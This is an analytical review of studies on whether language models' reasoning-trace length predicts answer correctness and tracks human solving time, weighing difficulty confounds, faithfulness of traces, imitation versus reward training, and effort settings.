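Researchers often use a statistic called AUROC to measure how well a signal such as trace length predicts success. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports an AUROC for output length as high as 0.965 on one test, from a model without reasoning training.

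Most of such a figure can come from differences in difficulty. If λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

With one attempt per problem, λ is zero. Even with the eight attempts per problem that Althoubi collected, a wrong answer can be compared with at most seven right answers to the same problem, but usually with hundreds or thousands of right answers to other problems.

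Bulut shows that a problem's difficulty alone can predict fairly well whether an attempt succeeds. For 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem had an AUROC of 0.873. Another predictor, which used a smaller model's internal activity after its first four tokens, had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, within them. That predictor didn't use length, and Feng and colleagues found that length does give some information about success within problems. But a high AUROC for length pooled across problems isn't evidence of that, because difficulty alone could produce it.

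Response times have the same weakness. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025) gave six models 1,766 multiple-choice questions on oral and facial surgery. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on questions it got wrong and 2.0 seconds on those it got right, while GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, took 0.2 seconds on both. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model extends its reasoning when its first approach fails, but the questions o3 got wrong may also have been harder. The times for single questions are doubtful too, because the researchers timed the questions in batches of ten.

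When a reader has only one answer to judge, a long trace is mainly a sign that the model found the problem hard. That is a reason to check the answer but a poor basis for rejecting it, because *U-Space* (2026) found that the lengths of right and wrong traces overlap heavily. Treating length as a sign of care is riskier. People who spend longer than others on a puzzle are more likely to have solved it, but a model's longer attempts at a hard problem are usually less likely to be correct.

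A short trace can also be a sign of failure. On two of the 22 problems that Bulut examined closely, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered with hardly any reasoning.

Making a model write less won't necessarily make it more accurate. Carlon and colleagues compared GPT-OSS at lower and high effort on the same questions, cutting off each high-effort run at the length where the lower-effort run had finished. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. But at a fixed cut-off of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from lower-effort runs that had already finished. When both runs were still going, neither was reliably more accurate. High effort could be more accurate if it had time to finish.

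Length is more useful for choosing among several attempts at the same problem. Feng and colleagues generated 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and kept the one with the shortest trace. This beat a random choice for most models, though not for GPT-OSS-120B. Choosing the trace with the smallest share of abandoned steps worked better, and it improved accuracy for every model they tested.

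## Competing explanations of why token use follows human time

Token counts tend to rise with human time across problems, though people and models often spend effort differently on a single problem. Researchers offer three main explanations for the match. Problems that take people longer may require more steps from any solver, reward training may have taught models to ration their effort, or models may have learned the usual length of each kind of answer.

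### What each explanation predicts

Adding three numbers takes one more step than adding two, both for a person with a pencil and for a model that writes out its work. If token use follows human time mostly because some problems require more steps than others, people and models need not have much in common beyond working in steps.

Rationing effort requires more of a model, which has to keep working while that is likely to improve its answer and stop otherwise. Training that rewards right answers could teach this, because attempts that stop too early are often wrong. "The models explore the problem space themselves," de Varda told MIT News, and training reinforces the actions that lead to a reward. People also tend to stop when more thought no longer seems worthwhile, so similar pressures could have led people and models to similar habits.

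A model could rely on a learned sense of length instead of judging its progress. Language models train on worked solutions, which are longer for competition problems than for simple sums. A model could recognize the kind of question and write an answer of the usual length, much as a student might fill two pages because an exam question is worth 20 marks.

These explanations overlap, since the solutions in the training data may be long because their authors needed the steps. But they lead to different predictions:

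| | After training to imitate another model's traces | On unfamiliar kinds of problem | Without the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem structure | Correspondence stays, if the model still works in steps | Stays, if the model can solve them | Accuracy falls on problems with many steps |
| Rationed effort | Weakens | Stays, if the model can judge its progress | Accuracy falls most where the model wrote most |
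| Learned length | Carries over from the imitated traces | Disappears | Accuracy need not fall |

### Letters about the MIT study

Three letters in *PNAS* criticized the MIT study in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. According to Hu and Wang's summary, Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism, and compared a bird with a car. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, but nobody could work out from their travel times that one has wings and the other an engine.

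De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this. In their reply, according to Hu and Wang, they defended the match at the "rational" level, which concerns what a solver is trying to achieve with limited resources, but not at the "algorithmic" level, which concerns the steps it takes. They also acknowledged that the question needs more evidence. Their position is still open to challenge, because a rational-level explanation assumes that a model's token use depends on how much it would gain from using more, and a correlation between tokens and human time can't test that assumption.

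Vankov and colleagues tested whether the correlations between token use and human time reflect reasoning like people's by varying the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces. If so, they argue, longer traces should have made the model more accurate and shorter ones less accurate, but accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks, even without a trace.

The tasks are too easy for longer traces to help much, since R1 already got at least 94% right on five of the six. GPT-OSS-120B's results without a trace suggest that it can do most of these problems within its layers, so their structure doesn't force it to write the steps down. Yet its written traces tend to be longer on the problems that take people longer. Similarly, someone who takes two seconds over one sum and three over another might get both right if hurried, but the difference in time would still reflect a difference in difficulty.

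Vankov and colleagues prefer the learned-length explanation. They say developers train reasoning models on data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations, so the models may just reproduce those lengths. This explanation fits the result obtained without a reasoning trace, but they didn't test it directly. DeepSeek's R1-Zero would be a good test because its reinforcement learning used no demonstrations, although its pretraining text surely included worked solutions. If its token counts follow human time as closely as R1's do, demonstrations of reasoning can't be the main cause.

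The letter also includes a sample trace from a Qwen model to illustrate the problem, and Hu and Wang say its criticism extends to long traces for sums as simple as 2 + 2. Citing the reply by de Varda and colleagues, they explain that even a trivial question requires a minimum number of tokens, and that token counts rise from there with difficulty. Adding a fixed minimum doesn't change a correlation, so a long trace for 2 + 2 is good evidence against proportionality but hardly any evidence against correlation.

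Vankov and colleagues have a more general worry about inferring similarity from correlations. Centaur, the model trained to predict people's choices, fits many experiments closely. But when other researchers tested its memory for digits well beyond the range in which people succeed, it repeated 256 of them perfectly. An equivalent test for reasoning models would use problems that are very hard for people but easy for models, or the reverse, and the tasks in the MIT study include few of these.

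De Varda and colleagues took their results as a challenge to the view that human-like thinking needs an architecture that manipulates symbols. Vankov and colleagues also object to this conclusion in their letter, pointing out that reasoning models may themselves have learned to process symbols. If they have, their match with people would not show whether symbols are necessary, whatever causes the match.

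### Whether the text matches the computation

Hu's letter is about whether traces are faithful, meaning how accurately the text describes the computation that produced the answer. A model might write "carry the 1" even though its network computed the sum another way. Hu suggested that traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model generates next without describing how it solves the problem. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can predict human effort even if the trace isn't faithful. Hu and Wang agree, and compare traces with what people say when they think aloud, which isn't a transparent record either.

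There is fairly strong evidence that reasoning traces can be unfaithful. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes an experiment by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University in which replacing a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. In another experiment, at New York University, strings of dots worked as well as readable reasoning. Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory. The words hardly matter as long as they make the right answer more likely to come next.

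Counting tokens is still reasonable after both experiments. Each dot requires another pass through the network, so a model could do useful computation while writing dots, and the number of dots would measure how much it could do. If anything, the result with dots supports using the number of tokens, rather than their content, to measure computation.

A result from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, is harder to reconcile with token counts as a measure of effort. Between 30% and 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and accuracy barely suffered when the researchers cut half of them, according to Quanta Magazine. How much this weakens the correlation between token counts and human time depends on how the useless steps are distributed across problems. If they made up half of every trace,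 the correlation would be the same. But if the useless share varied between 30% and 60% from problem to problem, two traces of 1,000 tokens could contain 700 and 400 useful tokens, so one would represent 1.75 times as much useful work as the other. That is enough to change the order of problems of similar difficulty, but not to hide the difference between a sum and a grid puzzle.

Useless reasoning steps could even strengthen the correlation between token use and human time, if a model adds more of them on questions that look hard and those questions also take people longer. Removing the least influential steps from each trace and recomputing the correlation would show whether this happens.

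Researchers on both sides agreed that negative results, especially those from small open models, may not apply to the latest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that some well-known failures of reasoning models reported by Apple researchers came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Outsiders can't easily check whether newer models differ, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning traces. Most of the evidence for a correspondence with human time also comes from open models, so it has the same limitation.

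### How training changes the match

If training with rewards made token use follow human time, a model without that training should show little of this pattern. In the MIT study, the correlation between token use and human time within tasks averaged 0.57 for R1 and 0.44 for its base model. Hu and colleagues found a smaller gap on six of the seven tasks, with averages of 0.64 for R1 and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. R1's token use also followed human time more closely in Arthur's test of everyday explanations, but the difference was not significant.

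All three comparisons point the same way, so reward training probably does increase the correspondence, but ordinary models already show most of it. Token counts from reasoning models explain about 32% of the variance in human time in the MIT study, compared with 19% for ordinary models. In Hu and colleagues' study, the figures are 41% and 31%. An ordinary model that writes out its steps must therefore get much of its correspondence from something other than reward training, either the steps that the problems need or the lengths of the solutions it has read. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a clean example of a model without reward training, though, since Hu and colleagues describe it as trained on human feedback, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

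The six smaller models trained to imitate R1's traces provide the most direct test so far of the idea that models learn suitable lengths from demonstrations. R1's token counts follow human time closely, but the imitators' token counts had an average correlation with human time of only 0.34, significantly lower than the 0.53 for the same models without that training (p = .011).

Imitation raised the models' average accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0% and brought the overall length of their traces close to R1's. But the models didn't learn which problems get the longest traces from R1. Hu and colleagues standardized the logarithms of the token counts within each task and compared them problem by problem. The imitators' counts had an average correlation of 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 before imitation. That drop could be due to chance (p = .09), but imitation should have raised the correlation,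 and there is no sign that it did.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the imitators write about 2.44 times as much as their earlier versions, whatever the problem's difficulty. A fixed multiplier can't explain why their token counts track human time less closely, because multiplying every count by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. Since the correlation fell, the imitators must have lengthened some traces much more than others, in ways unrelated to human time. The 2.44 figure comes from a regression on average tokens divided by accuracy, which describes the models' overall efficiency and doesn't show how the increase varied between problems.

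Some of the drop from 0.53 to 0.34 may come from how Hu and colleagues took their measurements. They ran each model at temperature zero, and Arthur's results suggest that the correlation for a small model can rise noticeably with repeated runs at a higher temperature. Hu and colleagues also counted only the text between the markers for the imitators, but the full output, including the answer, for the earlier versions. These choices seem unlikely to explain the whole drop, as they would have to if imitation passes on the right lengths.

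Hu and colleagues' explanation is that imitation training gives every token equal weight, whether it is filler or a crucial step, while reward training reinforces a long trace only if it led to a right answer. The contrast is real but less sharp than this suggests, because DeepSeek's procedure scored each attempt as a whole and so also reinforced the filler in successful attempts. Over many attempts, though, filler that doesn't help should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so its reinforcement should roughly cancel out. This can't happen in imitation training, which has no failed attempts to compare with.

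Their conclusion that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement and not from imitation is still too strong, because the models without imitation training reached 0.53 and DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.56. Reward training may contribute more by preserving the correspondence as traces become much longer than by creating it. Hu and colleagues propose starting reinforcement learning from a teacher's traces. If that restored the imitators' correlation to 0.53 or above, it would be much better evidence for rationing than comparing models of different sizes.

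### Mazes and search traces

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, set up a task where they knew exactly how long each trace should be. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each a 30 by 30 grid paired with a record of how a standard search method called A* had solved it. A* repeatedly examines the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. The record has one entry for each cell A* adds to its list of cells to examine and one for each cell it examines, so its length is proportional to the work A* did.

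The model solved 80% of new mazes made by the same method as its training mazes, and its trace lengths on them correlated with the lengths of the true A* records. On mazes made by one of the other methods, the correlation disappeared. In mazes with no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 and sometimes reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens without answering. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation the problem needs.

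Learned length predicts this result, which is hardly surprising in a model that learned only by imitation. The result is weaker evidence about models like R1. Palod and colleagues argue that reward training gives no more reason to expect suitable lengths, because the reward depends only on the final answer. But R1-Zero's traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands under that kind of reward, so rewarding answers can change length indirectly.

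The empty mazes are also less striking than they seem. If the start and the goal are in opposite corners of an empty grid, every cell lies on some shortest path and has the same total. Depending on how A* breaks ties, it may examine most of the 900 cells, so a long trace isn't always excessive by the paper's own measure. And since the model failed on 95 of the 100 mazes, many of its long traces come from failed attempts. Large models' longest attempts at hard problems often fail too.

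For large reasoning models, the maze results are mainly a reason for caution about unfamiliar problems. Sums, syllogisms and everyday stories are all common in training text, so the MIT tasks can't distinguish a model that adjusts to difficulty from one that has learned typical lengths for such problems. The weak results on made-up words are consistent with learned lengths, but they have other plausible causes. A better test would use a puzzle invented after the model's training, with rules simple enough that the model can learn them from the prompt and usually find the answer.

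### Counting steps and choosing strategies

Invented tasks of this kind exist, but nobody has timed people on them. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models what was in effect a list of switches, along with several trials that recorded which switches were on and whether a light came on. Exactly two switches controlled the light through a known logical rule, and the model had to find them. The 3,000 problems each had between 3 and 16 switches.

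A solver can check every pair of switches against the trials, or go through the trials and cross out the pairs that each one rules out. With 3 switches there are only 3 pairs to check, but with 16 there are 120, and crossing out pairs saves a lot of work under some rules. Suppose that 8 of the 16 switches are on and the light is on. This trial leaves 28 possible pairs if the rule is that both switches must be on, and 64 if exactly one of them must be on.

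DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen reasoning model mostly checked pairs when there were few switches and did more crossing out as the number of switches grew. They did less crossing out under the "exactly one" rule, where it helps less. Another language model classified the strategies from the traces, and its labels matched human labels on 86% of a test sample. Trace length grew roughly linearly with both the number of switches and the number of trials, and was greater under the "exactly one" rule.

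Hu, Roshan and Varma see this as "resource rationality", the use of limited computation where it brings the most benefit. They stress that it appeared without any explicit reward for saving computation. Choosing a strategy according to how much computation it saves looks more like rationing than like copying a standard length. But DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary Qwen model showed the same shift, so it can't depend on the kind of reward training that produced R1. R1's attempts also had a maximum length during training, which may have contributed by implicitly discouraging long attempts.

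The growth in trace length is easier to explain by the structure of the problems. More switches and more trials make a larger table, so a model would write more even if it only copied the table into its trace. The "exactly one" rule is better evidence because it adds work without enlarging the table. It leaves more pairs to examine after each trial, and a person would have to examine them too. Human times on the same problems would show whether the rule slows people by a similar amount.

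Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, separated two kinds of complexity that usually go together: the number of possible states in a task and the number of steps it takes. Following a light switch through 50 flips involves two states and 50 steps, while following a dial with 50 positions through two turns involves 50 states and two steps. The trace length at which a model was most likely to be right was greater on tasks with more steps, but not on tasks with more states. This favours the problem-structure explanation and narrows it to the claim that each extra step a solver has to track needs some extra text.

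Problem structure can't explain why R1 used 300 more tokens to square a number than to sum numbers and then square the result, which takes an extra step. A tendency to write at length about certain kinds of question would explain that result better.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the correspondence between token counts and human time depends on how much a model is told to reason. They ran both GPT-OSS models on their six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correspondence might improve with more effort, it might be best at medium effort because the models stop too soon at low effort and go on too long at high effort, or the setting might make no difference.

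The effort setting made almost no difference to the correlation between token use and human time. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within tasks, it averaged about 0.51 at each setting. Hu and Wang compared the settings in pairs using Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if there is an effect by their probability if there is none. The three factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely without an effect. This is inconclusive by the usual convention, which requires a factor below one third for moderate evidence of no effect.

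The estimates are more precise than the Bayes factors suggest. The reported t value for low against high effort implies a standard error of about 0.03 on Fisher's scale, which makes an average change in the correlation of more than about 0.06 unlikely. But the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces on the two arithmetic tasks, which supply 4 of the 12 pairs in each comparison. With nearly the same token counts, the correlations for those pairs had to be nearly the same too.

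Hu and Wang anticipated this risk, writing that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. They nevertheless treat the stability as evidence that training fixes how a model distributes its effort, and argue that a coincidence between unrelated processes would be unlikely to survive an intervention. But a coincidental correlation would survive if the setting barely changed token counts, or if it multiplied every count by the same factor, as a thirteenfold increase like GPT-5.1's on Rush Hour might. The stability is therefore compatible with all three explanations.

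The same weakness affects part of the argument by Vankov and colleagues, who used the same three settings on the same tasks. If high effort barely lengthened GPT-OSS-120B's arithmetic traces, there was no reason to expect its arithmetic accuracy to change. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the condition that removed the trace.

Hu and Wang's comparisons of easier and harder sums are more informative. Models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. In the other, GPT-OSS-20B used almost the same number for one-digit and two-digit sums written in words (p = .985). People were slower on the harder sums in all eight comparisons, significantly so in six. A model that set the length of its reasoning by the length of the prompt would not use more tokens just because a sum required carrying. However, the effect of carrying in sums written in digits fell short of significance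 when Hu and Wang pooled the two models (p ≈ .08).

They argue that learned response lengths can't easily explain such fine distinctions, or why the larger model matches people better. Problem structure does explain the comparisons better than a crude habit such as writing 200 tokens for any sum. But a model could have learned from millions of worked examples that sums with a carry take a few more words, and a larger model would probably learn this more precisely. Two models from one family are also too few to show that the match improves with size.

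Hu and Wang interpret the effort setting as an upper limit on the length of a trace rather than a factor that scales it. Easy sums would never reach the limit, which would explain why their traces stayed the same length. Harder problems would be a fairer test because the setting has a large effect on them. OpenAI's plot of the GPT-OSS models' results on AIME 2025 and on graduate-level science questions has a length axis that runs from 2,000 tokens to 16,000 or 32,000. If low effort limits length, token counts on such problems should level off as human time increases, and the log-log slope should be lower at low effort than at high. If low effort instead shortens every trace by about the same factor, the slope should stay the same.
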